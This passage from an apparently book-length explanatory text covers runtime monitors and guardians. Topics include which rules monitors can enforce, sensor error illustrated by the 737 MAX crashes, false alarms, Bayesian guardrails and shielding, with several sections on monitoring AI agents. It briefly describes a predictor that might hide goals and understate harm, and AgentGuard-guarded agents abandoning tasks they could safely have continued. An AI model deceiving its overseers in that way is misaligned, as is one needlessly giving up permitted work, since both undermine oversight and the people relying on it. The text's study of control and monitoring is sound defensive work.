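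## Which rules a monitor can enforce

A guardian cannot enforce every law that a formula can state correctly. For example, a law might require a firm to delete a customer's data eventually. Temporal logic can express this duty with little more than the operator F ("eventually"), but no record of the firm's actions so far can prove a breach, because the firm might still delete the data tomorrow. Better sensors or a faster computer would not remove this limit, which comes from the kind of rule. Since 2000, computer scientists have worked out which kinds a monitor can enforce.

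An enforcer must stop every violation and leave lawful behaviour unaltered. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, call these requirements soundness and transparency. Either is easy to achieve alone, by blocking everything or by blocking nothing. A missed violation breaks soundness, and a false alarm that leads to an intervention breaks transparency.

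### Monitors that can only halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the basic result. It considers a monitor that watches a program's steps and terminates the program when the next step would break the rule. Firewalls and most operating system access controls work this way. Such a monitor can base its decision only on the steps so far. It cannot predict later steps or find out what the program would have done with different inputs.

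This restricts the rules it can enforce. The rule must judge each run by itself, because the monitor observes only one. No later step may repair a breach, because the program might stop before the repair. And every breach must become definite after a finite number of steps, or the monitor would never have an occasion to act. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, like the 10-metre rule for the following car. In symbols, if P is the set of lawful traces, P is a safety property when, for every trace σ outside P:

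there is a number i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ, and σ[..i]τ means those steps followed by τ. For the 10-metre rule, i is the step at which the gap closes to 10 metres. For eventual deletion, no such i exists, because a continuation that deletes the data makes the trace lawful. Computer scientists call a rule a liveness property if every finite trace can be continued into a lawful one.

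Schneider proved that a monitor that can only halt a system can enforce only safety properties. If the intended rule is not a safety property, the monitor can enforce a stricter safety property instead, but it will then also stop some runs that obey the rule.

### A security automaton, step by step

Schneider described these monitors as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, including a starting state. For each state, it lists the steps the program may take and the state each step leads to. If the program attempts a step that is not listed for the current state, the monitor halts the program. Schneider's first example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. A bank could use the same design to stop an AI agent from making external transfers after it has read restricted data.

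The guardian only has to track whether the agent has read any restricted data. Its automaton needs two states, "clear" and "exposed", and starts in "clear".

| Current state | Agent reads restricted data | Agent makes an external transfer | Agent does anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Allow, move to exposed | Allow, stay clear | Allow, stay clear |
| Exposed | Allow, stay exposed | Halt the agent | Allow, stay exposed |

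Suppose the agent emails a price list to a customer, opens a restricted file, saves a summary in an internal folder, and then emails the same price list to a second customer. The first email leaves the automaton in "clear". Opening the file moves it to "exposed", and saving the summary changes nothing. The second email has no permitted step from "exposed", so the guardian halts the agent before the email goes out. The second email would have been allowed if the agent had not opened the restricted file. The guardian stores only the current state, however long the trace becomes.

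The guardian applied the written rule correctly, but the bank's concern was that restricted data might leak, and the second email contained none. The automaton also depends on how its designers define a transfer. Schneider points out that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that the definition has to cover them all.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

Many guardians can do more than halt a system. Ligatti and colleagues model them as edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one it did not attempt. An edit automaton can therefore hold back a series of doubtful actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect. It releases the actions if the series turns out to be lawful, much as a database handles transactions.

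Because an edit automaton can hold actions back, it can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical analysis of monitors for AI agents, gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. A payment without a confirmation is not yet a breach, so a halting monitor never reaches a step at which the rule has been broken. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both, so a payment that is never confirmed is never sent.

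Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce any infinite renewal property, provided that a program can check whether each finite trace is lawful and that doing nothing is lawful. Under such a rule, an endless run is lawful exactly when it keeps returning to a point where everything done so far is lawful. A series of payments, each confirmed before the next, returns to such a point after every confirmation. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. It excludes the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could obey that rule while always opening a new file before closing the previous one. Its trace would never reach a point where every file was closed, so the edit automaton would never release the actions it was holding.

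Holding an action back also fails if something outside the system has to respond to it. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send the email. The payment rule has the same problem if the confirmation must come from the recipient's bank, which cannot confirm money it has not received. Ray therefore models an agent's monitor as a gate that must decide on each action before it takes effect. The gate cannot take back a payment it has allowed, and blocking the payment alters a run that might have been lawful. Ray proves that such gates can enforce only safety properties, as in Schneider's original result.

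### Events that a monitor can only observe

There are even some safety properties that a monitor cannot enforce. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because the rule is definitely broken once the time runs out. A monitor can't prevent that by halting the program, since time keeps passing. If the limit counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

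Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general condition. They distinguish controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A halting monitor can enforce a rule only if every breach occurs at a controllable event. Their first example forbids anyone to log in for three time units after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can refuse the login, so the rule is enforceable. Their second example requires a system to deliver within three time units of a request. Three ticks without a delivery are still lawful, but the fourth breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot block it. If the monitor halted the system earlier, it might prevent a delivery that would have been on time.

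A guardian can also enforce some rules by acting on its own initiative. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) translates parts of the European Union's data-protection regulation into logic and labels each event as observable, suppressable or causable. The enforcer can bring about a causable event itself. Erasing data becomes causable if engineers give the enforcer a command that removes specific items from the database. The same legal duty can therefore be enforceable on one company's system and unenforceable on another's, so a regulator that wants automatic erasure may have to require companies to provide such a command as well as requiring the erasure itself.

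Hublet and colleagues use a tool called WhyEnf, which checks whether a formula belongs to a class that the tool can enforce with the listed capabilities. A regulator could run such a check before adopting a rule. Legal experts would still have to compare the formula with the law, and the researchers' preliminary case study did not involve legal experts.

### Rules about sets of runs

A monitor cannot judge some rules from a single run, even after the run has finished. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) illustrate this with response times in *Hyperproperties*. Suppose a service handles the same number of requests in each of ten runs, and takes 0.5 seconds on average in nine of them and 3 seconds in the tenth. The tenth run breaks a contract that requires an average below one second in every run, but the service complies with a contract that requires an average below one second over all runs, because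 its overall average is 0.75 seconds. A monitor that observes only the tenth run cannot check the second contract, because compliance also depends on the other nine runs.

The first contract is a trace property, which is a set of permitted traces. The second is a hyperproperty, which is a set of permitted sets of traces. Each of these inner sets contains every trace that one system could produce, so a hyperproperty applies to a whole system rather than a single run.

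Confidentiality often takes this form. An email leaks restricted data if it would have been different had the data been different, and checking this requires comparing the actual run with one that never took place. The bank's automaton therefore enforces a cruder rule. To prevent leaks through external transfers, it forbids all of them, including harmless ones, once the agent has read restricted data.

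Blocking is also less safe with hyperproperties, because removing some of a system's possible runs can create a violation, which cannot happen with a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that arbitrarily chooses to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its output reveals nothing about the secret, because 0 and 1 are both possible whatever the secret is. Removing the first two options makes every output reveal the secret.

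### Five regulatory duties

The table applies these distinctions to five duties. "Blocking" here includes halting the system.

| Duty | Kind of rule | Is blocking enough? | What a guardian with more powers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a speed limit | Safety property | Yes, if the guardian can limit the car's speed early enough | Brake before a lower limit begins |
| Report an incident within a deadline | Safety property broken by the passage of time | No | File the report before the deadline |
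| Delete data eventually | Liveness property | No | Erase the data by a chosen date |
| Treat loan applicants equally across groups | Statistic over many decisions, or a hyperproperty | No, if it judges each decision separately | Change later decisions to bring the groups' rates closer |
| Act with reasonable care | No complete specification | No | Enforce specific substitutes, such as a safe distance |

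A speed limit is the easiest of the five to enforce, but the guardian has to act early enough. It controls the accelerator and brakes but can only observe a downhill slope or a new speed sign. If the limit drops from 100 to 50 km/h and the car brakes at 4 m/s², the car needs about 72 metres to slow down, so a guardian that reacts at the sign is too late. It needs the sign's location in advance and has to keep the car out of any position from which it could no longer comply.

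A rule that an incident must be reported within, say, 72 hours has the same structure as Basin and colleagues' delivery rule. Shutting the system down after the incident does not remove the deadline. A guardian that can file reports could wait until shortly before the deadline and file one if nobody else had. This would satisfy Hublet and colleagues' transparency test, under which an enforcer acts only when inaction would lead to a breach. This approach would guarantee only that a report arrives on time. If the law also requires an accurate account of the cause, the guardian can supply only what its records contain, and it cannot report an incident it failed to recognise.

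A guardian that can erase data can guarantee eventual deletion, but it cannot do so transparently. If the duty has no date, erasure never becomes strictly necessary on any given day, so the guardian may always be deleting data that the firm would have lawfully deleted later. Regulators can solve this by setting a deadline, such as "within 30 days", which a guardian with an erase command can meet. Another solution is to treat the end of a run as the deadline. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for AI agents that blocks a forbidden action at once but judges an obligation still waiting for a later step only when the run ends. By then the monitor can report the omission but can no longer prevent it.

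Reasonable care fails at an earlier stage because its open texture prevents it from being written as a complete formula that could be classified. Ray's theorem assumes that something outside the gate correctly answers questions such as whether an email contains personal information, and its guarantee holds only relative to those answers. Nearly all of a reasonable-care rule would be a question of this kind. A guardian could reliably block every action that a human or machine judge called careless, but its decisions would be only as accurate as the judge's. Parts of data protection have the same difficulty. According to *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018), checking that a company collects no more data than its purpose requires first needs a precise definition of "purpose".

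### Equal treatment in lending

Suppose a lender receives applications from groups A and B, whose finances are similar, and the rule lets their acceptance rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. The lender's program refuses an applicant from group B because of a short credit history. It has also refused people from group A for that reason, so the refusal looks lawful, as does every other refusal. The invented figures below show the result when a guardian totals the decisions. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if every applicant had a 50% chance of acceptance.

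| Decisions so far | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Gap | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 20 points | About 50% |
| 80 | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 20 points | About 9% |
| 200 | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 20 points | Less than 1% |

After 20 decisions, the gap is twice the permitted size, but a lender that treats everyone alike would produce a gap this large about half the time. After 200 decisions, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The lender has by then refused 60 people from group B, 20 of whom would have received loans at group A's approval rate. The guardian can raise an alarm at that point, but it could not have identified those 20 refusals as they happened.

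Whether the rule is a hyperproperty depends on what counts as a run. If each application is a separate run, the rule is a hyperproperty because it depends on many runs, as average response time does. If the lender's whole history is one run, the rule is a trace property, and a guardian can compute the gap by keeping four counts. This comparison of acceptance rates is called demographic parity. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) notes that it ignores background factors that may matter, and describes an alternative, conditional statistical parity, that accounts for them. For instance, a lender might compare only applicants with similar incomes. A third possible rule is that each applicant must receive the answer they would have received as a member of the other group. Checking this always requires a second run. An auditor can produce one by resubmitting an altered application,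 but a guardian that only watches real decisions cannot.

Whether a monitor can check a fairness rule also depends on when the rule must hold. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) distinguishes running fairness, which must hold at every moment after an initial period, from limit fairness, which concerns the long-run average of the decisions. The initial period is necessary because after a single decision the acceptance rate is either 0 or 100 per cent. Running fairness is a safety property, but limit fairness is a liveness property, and no monitor can verify it without assumptions about future decisions. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) proves this with a process that produces only zeros up to some unknown point and only ones afterwards. Until the switch, its record is identical to that of a process that never switches.

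A guardian with the power to change decisions can still guarantee that the totals comply at a fixed date. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents programs that take each person's group and the classifier's recommendation as input, then issue the final decision. They reverse as few recommendations as possible, or the least disruptive ones, while keeping the gap between groups within the limit at the end. In experiments on well-known datasets, every run with a fixed end date met the limit.

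The correction can be unfair to later applicants, however. Suppose that after 180 of the 200 decisions the lender has accepted 54 of 90 applicants from A and 36 of 90 from B, and that ten more will apply from each group. To bring the final acceptance rates within 10 percentage points of each other, the guardian could accept no more than two of the remaining applicants from A and all ten from B, for totals of 56 and 46. The last applicants from A could be refused because of earlier decisions about other people, while the applicants from B whom the lender had wrongly refused would still have no loan. Waiting makes this worse, because one decision among a thousand can move an average by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

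The energy shields of 2026 intervene more gradually. They reverse decisions at random, with a probability that rises as the imbalance grows. This avoids a burst of reversals near the limit, but the short-term guarantee holds only with high probability, and two identical applicants may receive different answers by chance.

Both kinds of correction can also conflict with another legal duty. To balance the totals, the guardian has to check each applicant's group and sometimes base the decision on it. The bank in the Etzionis' thought experiment forbids its lending program to use race at all, and a guardian that corrected the program's decisions this way would break that rule.

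## Judging a breach from incomplete information

The results on enforceable rules assume that the trace is accurate. A guardian that enforces the 10-metre rule will still let a car come too close if its radar measures 14 metres when the true gap is 9. Its verdict depends on sensor readings and log entries, which may differ from what happened, and it often has to act before anyone can check them.

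### Sources of error

A faulty sensor is the simplest source of error, but missing and late records have similar effects. Suppose a trading firm may hold at most 10,000 shares in a company. The guardian's log shows 6,000, but does not yet include a purchase of 3,000 made a moment ago. An order for another 2,000 appears to bring the total to 8,000, so the guardian allows it, and the firm ends up with 11,000. The guardian could instead count every order as soon as it is allowed, but it would then raise false alarms by including orders that later fail.

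Sometimes the party being checked supplies the information. A guardian that reads a firm's own log can establish only that the log describes lawful behaviour, so Marino and Lane want the facts their Inspector receives to be verifiable. Wrong labels on an AI agent's messages can also mislead its guardian.

If a guardian shares sensors with the operational system, a sensor error affects both. Suppose a car's camera fails to register a stopped lorry once in 1,000 encounters. If the guardian has its own radar with the same failure rate, and the two fail independently, both miss the lorry once in a million encounters. If the guardian uses the same camera, both miss it once in 1,000, and the guardian adds no protection against this failure. Separate sensors can also fail for a common reason, such as heavy snow, so a second sensor usually adds less protection than it would if the failures were independent.

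### MCAS and the false angle reading

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a new flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, it moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was too high. MCAS compared a measurement with a threshold and intervened, as a guardian does, but it was not a guardian in the regulatory sense because it did not check another program against a legal limit. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.

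Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the sequence from the flight recorders. The two angle-of-attack sensors read normally during the takeoff roll. Shortly after lift-off, the left reading jumped to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right one never exceeded 15.3. The false value set off the stall warning on the captain's side, and the left-hand airspeed and altitude readings began to differ from those on the right.

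Once the flaps were up, the automatic system pushed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain pulled back with more than 90 pounds of force and used the electric trim to raise the nose. Five seconds after he stopped trimming, the system activated again. A third activation did not move the stabiliser. The fourth came about five seconds after the crew's last trim input and moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 0 is fully nose-down. The recordings end 23 seconds after that activation began, and everyone on board died.

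Investigators disagreed about the crew's part in the accident. BEA (2023), the French air accident authority, accepted the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before the system activated. Its American counterpart, the NTSB (2023), also objected that the investigation paid too little attention to human performance.

MCAS had already contributed to the loss of a Lion Air aircraft off Indonesia in October 2018, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's left sensor was a replacement with an error of about 21 degrees, which the installation test had not revealed. The contributing factors listed in the Indonesian findings, excerpted in World of Aviation (2019), include the reliance on one sensor and Boeing's failure to correctly enable a warning that the sensors disagreed.

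Incomplete reporting from the aircraft's previous flight also mattered. That crew had stopped the repeated MCAS activations by switching off the electric stabiliser trim. After landing, they reported some faults, but not the stall warning or their use of the trim switches. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that the absent disagreement warning also hid the fault from maintenance staff. On the next morning's flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes.

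Both aircraft had a second sensor that contradicted the false reading. A guardian that compares two sensors can detect a disagreement, but the disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong. The guardian can then take no action or test whether each reading is plausible. A jump to 74.5 degrees in under a second is implausible. A third sensor would allow a majority vote. The pilots' repeated corrections were further evidence of a fault, but MCAS resumed after each one. Boeing has since redesigned how the angle sensors work with MCAS.

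### Rare breaches and false alarms

A guardian with sound sensors still makes some mistakes, and when breaches are rare, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose an operational system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are breaches. The guardian catches 99% of the breaches and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 lawful actions. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 of its alarms is correct.

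Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula:

P(breach | alarm) = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the share of all actions that are breaches, s is the share of breaches that the guardian catches, and f is the share of lawful actions that it flags. The table keeps s at 99% and varies p and f.

| Breaches per million actions | Lawful actions wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
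|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |

Catching every breach would add only one true alarm in the first row, so engineers gain much more by reducing the share of lawful actions flagged. One way to do this is to check each flagged action again. If the second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. But if both checks read the same faulty record, all 9,999 false alarms may remain.

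### False alarms in automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking must check constantly for a rare event. A system that made ten decisions a second and wrongly braked once in every million decisions would do so about once every 28 hours of driving.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating such errors in about 250,000 Daimler trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) counts 347 reports that may relate to the defect. Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by five miles an hour. Automatic brakes don't have to produce this many false alarms, because trucks of the same models and years with a different supplier's system had a significantly lower rate of claims.

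Other investigations found fewer crashes. Three of 475 reports about Honda cars involved a crash, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. The Brake Report says NHTSA analysed 264 cases for the Volkswagen Atlas, with two crashes and eight reports of injury.

NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers a related fault in the adaptive cruise control, rather than the emergency brakes, of 695,000 Teslas. About 25,900 reports described sudden slowing with nothing ahead, typically by 10 to 20 miles an hour, but NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said that closing it did not rule out a defect. Tesla supplied most of the reports and some of the data used in the analysis.

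None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, because they omit correct activations and any episodes that drivers never reported. They do show that the number of false alarms is a poor guide to how much harm they do. The Teslas had far more reports per vehicle than the trucks, but about 7% of the truck reports involved a crash.

### When to block an uncertain action

A guardian that is unsure whether an action is a breach can compare the expected costs of allowing and blocking it. Let p now be the probability that this particular action is a breach, H the harm if the guardian allows a breach, and C the cost of blocking. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it costs C. The guardian should therefore block when:

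p × H > C, or equivalently p > C / H

With a blocking cost of 50 and a harm of 100,000, the threshold is 50 / 100,000 = 0.0005, or one chance in 2,000.

In the example of a million actions, a randomly chosen action has a breach probability of 0.0001, so a guardian with no other information should allow it. An alarm raises the probability to about 0.0098, nearly 20 times the threshold of 0.0005, so the guardian should block the action, even though more than 99% of its alarms are false. Blocking all 10,098 flagged actions costs 504,900 and prevents harm worth 9,900,000. If each breach did harm worth only 1,000, the threshold would be 0.05, and blocking the same actions would cost about five times as much as it saved.

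This calculation assumes that blocking prevents all the harm and has the same downside, C, whether or not the action is a breach. If blocking has a downside only when the action is lawful, the threshold becomes C / (C + H). This barely changes the example, but it matters when a wrongful intervention is itself dangerous. For example, if C equals H, the guardian should intervene only when a breach is more likely than not.

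MCAS shows how badly designers can misjudge C. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing followed federal guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer. The Indonesian investigators concluded that this assumption, combined with the repeated activations, was inconsistent with Boeing's classification of the hazard as "major". C is low for a single false push that the pilots quickly correct, but not for more than 20 pushes caused by the same fault.

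Developers can measure some of the losses by running a system with and without its guardian. *AgentGuard* (2026) does this for an AI coding agent with 15 learned guardrails. Reviewers found 129 runs in which the guardrails prevented an abnormal action, and in 100 of those the agent still completed all its legitimate work. In 55 runs, some legitimate work was lost, often because the agent gave up on tasks it could safely have continued. In seven runs, the guardrails introduced abnormal behaviour that was absent without them. Developers would still need to assign a value to each kind of loss to weigh these results, and the balance would change with how often abnormal actions occur in ordinary use.

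### Who sets the values

The operator usually knows best how much is lost when an action is blocked, but other people may suffer the harm from a breach. A payment firm that set the values for both blocking and breaches could justify a high threshold by giving its own delays more weight than its customers' losses. A firm that is liable for breaches but not for false alarms has the opposite incentive and may block too much. With emergency braking, a false alarm also endangers the driver behind, who did not choose the system. These conflicts are a reason to have a regulator set the harm value or a maximum threshold, while the operator supplies evidence of the losses from blocking.

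The formula also needs a legal limit. If the loss from blocking an action is 50 and the harm from a breach is 30, the guardian would never block the action, even if it were certain to be a breach. An operator could then break the law whenever the loss from complying exceeded the harm from the breach. The formula is suitable for deciding what to do when a breach is uncertain, but not for deciding whether a known breach is acceptable.

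Even agreed values are of little use if the probabilities are wrong. Among 10,000 actions that each have a breach probability of 0.0005, about five should be breaches, but chance could easily produce two or eight. A tester would need a much larger sample of correctly judged actions to tell a risk of 0.0005 from one of 0.001. The probabilities also become outdated when the operational system changes. If an update reduced breaches from 100 to five per million actions, the probability of a breach after an alarm from the same guardian would be only 0.000495, just below the threshold, and blocking would no longer be worthwhile.

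### A guardrail based on cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail for cases where nobody knows the true probability of harm. The guardrail assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as data arrive. Each theory predicts how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. The guardrail uses the highest prediction from any theory that remains plausible, rather than an average, and rejects the action if that figure exceeds a threshold.

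Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The average prediction, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.00037, so a guardian that used this average with a threshold of 0.0005 would allow the action. The cautious guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α (a number the designer chooses) times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.05, it keeps A and B but drops C, because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The highest remaining prediction is 0.002, so the guardrail rejects the action. With α at 0.2, it would keep only A and allow the action.

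Bengio and colleagues prove the following bound:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories kept

The bound holds at every moment and for every action with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability. The true theory must therefore be among those considered and have a starting probability above zero. The data need not be independent samples from a fixed source, which matters for a guardian because the actions of a system in operation change what it observes later. A second, simpler result does require independent samples. It uses the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, and guarantees a safe estimate once there is enough data, but does not specify how much.

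The researchers tested the guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options to collect high rewards. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the game explodes and ends. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. A guardrail with α near 1 rarely rejected an action, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At middle values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

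Even in this small game, 95% confidence in the guarantee requires an extremely conservative guardrail. The 1,024 possible reward patterns were equally probable at the start, so α must be below about 0.00005. Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. A comparison guardrail that used the true probabilities still allowed frequent explosions when its threshold was 0.1, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

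### Obstacles outside the simulation

A guardian for a car or a bank could not list every possible theory or compute each one's exact probability. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and search for the cautious theory, and working with partial explanations instead of complete theories. But the proof assumes the probabilities are correct, and they leave open how to correct for a network's errors. They also leave open how to turn a description of harm in ordinary language into something whose probability a program can estimate, and how to limit excessive caution.

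The guardrail is also vulnerable to faulty records. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when the system records harm. While the recording works, the two theories make identical predictions, so data cannot favour the correct one. If the recording fails, the data start to favour the wrong one. A partial remedy is to treat interference with the records as a harm in its own right. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both theories until the first failure, so it can try to prevent that failure.

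### Later versions

The 2024 paper suggested limiting excessive caution by giving the agent a trusted mentor, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) pursues this idea. It describes a Bayesian agent that hands control to the mentor when its uncertainty makes pursuing its goal look risky. The researchers prove that the agent's average shortfall against the best available mentor shrinks towards zero over time. They also prove that, when acting on its own, the agent will not cause any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it. The protection is therefore only as good as the mentor. The researchers leave to future work any version that a computer could run.

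*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops Scientist AI, a design from 2025. Its central component is a predictor trained to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so an ordinary document enters as evidence that somebody made a statement, not as proof that the statement is true. A guardian could likewise treat a firm's log as a claim whose truth it still has to estimate.

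The guardrail in this design estimates the odds of harm if the system releases an answer or takes an action, and compares them with the odds if it does nothing. If the difference between the logarithms of the two odds exceeds a threshold, the system withholds its output and can switch to a fallback. Comparing the two keeps the guardrail from counting harm that would probably happen anyway against the action. However, the difference in logarithms depends only on the ratio of the odds, so an increase from one in a million to ten in a million counts the same as an increase from 1% to about 9%. A regulator concerned with total harm would treat those cases very differently and would need a separate limit on the absolute risk.

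The 2026 paper addresses a danger the earlier bound did not cover, which is that the predictor itself might have hidden goals and understate harm to serve them. According to its main theorem, training is unlikely to produce such a predictor under certain assumptions about the training process. The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Its standard for safety is based on what the predictor could infer from its data, so a predictor that had only a false sensor reading could meet the standard and still approve a harmful intervention.

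## Blocking, correcting and taking over from the system

A guardian that detects or expects a breach has to respond. In a payment system, it can refuse the payment, which leaves the money where it was. A moving car has no such neutral option, because it keeps moving even after the guardian blocks a command to accelerate.

Every form of intervention therefore depends on something that its designers established beforehand. The table lists the forms in order of force.

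| Intervention | What the guardian does | What designers must establish in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Alerts a person | The person can respond in time |
| Block | Refuses the action | A lawful action will remain, now and later |
| Correct | Changes the action as little as possible | How the system responds to commands, and how hard it can brake or steer |
| Take over | Switches to a fallback | That the fallback works, and the last moment at which it still works |
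| Stop | Halts the system | That standing still is safe in that place |

Warnings fail when nobody can act on them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a student pilot who passed out during a 9g turn in an F-16 over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude" and then "pull up", and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover, but he was unconscious and could not respond. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

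### When obeying the rule is not enough

A car that is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything yet, but no driver or program can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* uses this example to distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the rule now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the controller can keep satisfying it.

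For a car heading straight for a wall, the boundary of the safe set is easy to calculate. If d is the distance to the wall and b is the car's braking rate, the car can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies:

v ≤ √(2bd)

A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within 50 metres from speeds of up to 20 m/s. At 21 m/s it has not yet broken a rule, but it needs 55 metres to stop. A guardian therefore has to keep the car inside the safe set, and the methods below do this in different ways.

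### Shielding

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calculates the safe set by treating the problem as a game. The players are the operational system, which chooses actions, and its surroundings, which may do anything a model of them allows. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region contains every state from which the system can keep to the rule for ever, whatever the surroundings do. A shield is a program that permits an action only if every possible result lies in this region.

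Suppose a warehouse robot moves around eight squares. On each turn it stays where it is or moves one square up, down, left or right. It must never enter the stairwell. On a wet square, it might slide one square to the right instead of making the move it chose.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row A** | Dry | Dry | Dry | Dry |
| **Row B** | Dry | Wet | Wet | Stairwell |

The calculation works backwards from the stairwell:

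1. Start with every square except B4, the stairwell.
2. Remove B3, because a robot there may slide into the stairwell whatever move it chooses.
3. Remove B2, because a robot there may slide onto B3.
4. Check the five squares that remain. The robot can stay on any of them without sliding, so the calculation ends.

The winning region is A1, A2, A3, A4 and B1. A robot on A2 may stay or move left or right, but the shield blocks it from moving down. A monitor that checked only whether the next square was the stairwell would allow that move, and the robot would fall two slides later.

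The shield blocks actions based on what could happen, however unlikely it is. Even if the robot slid only once in a thousand turns, the shield would never let it fetch a box from B3. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield interferes as little as its model permits. It forbids an action only if, in some environment that fits the model, the action could lead to a breach that no later choice would be certain to prevent. A cruder model therefore makes the shield more restrictive.

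A shield's guarantee holds only if its model of the environment is correct. If someone spills water on B1, a robot there could slide all the way to the stairwell, but a shield computed before the spill would still let the robot onto that square. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the system wins whenever behaviour falls outside the model, so their proof does not cover such cases.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The resulting shield refuses to open the valve when the tank contains more than 93 litres, because three seconds of full flow could add 6 litres. The calculation derives the 93-litre limit from the rule and the model, so the regulator doesn't have to work out such limits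 by hand.

A shield can give the operational system a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the chosen action and replace it if necessary. Replacement is more practical for a guardian added to a finished product, because the product needs no changes. But if the system is still learning and the replacement action produces a good result, training may credit that result to the unsafe action, so the system never learns to avoid it. Developers can penalise the unsafe choice instead, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that this does not guarantee that the system will stop making it. In either case, the shield has to stay on after training. An override that switches it off could expose unsafe habits that nobody has seen, because the shield had always corrected them.

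### The smallest sufficient correction

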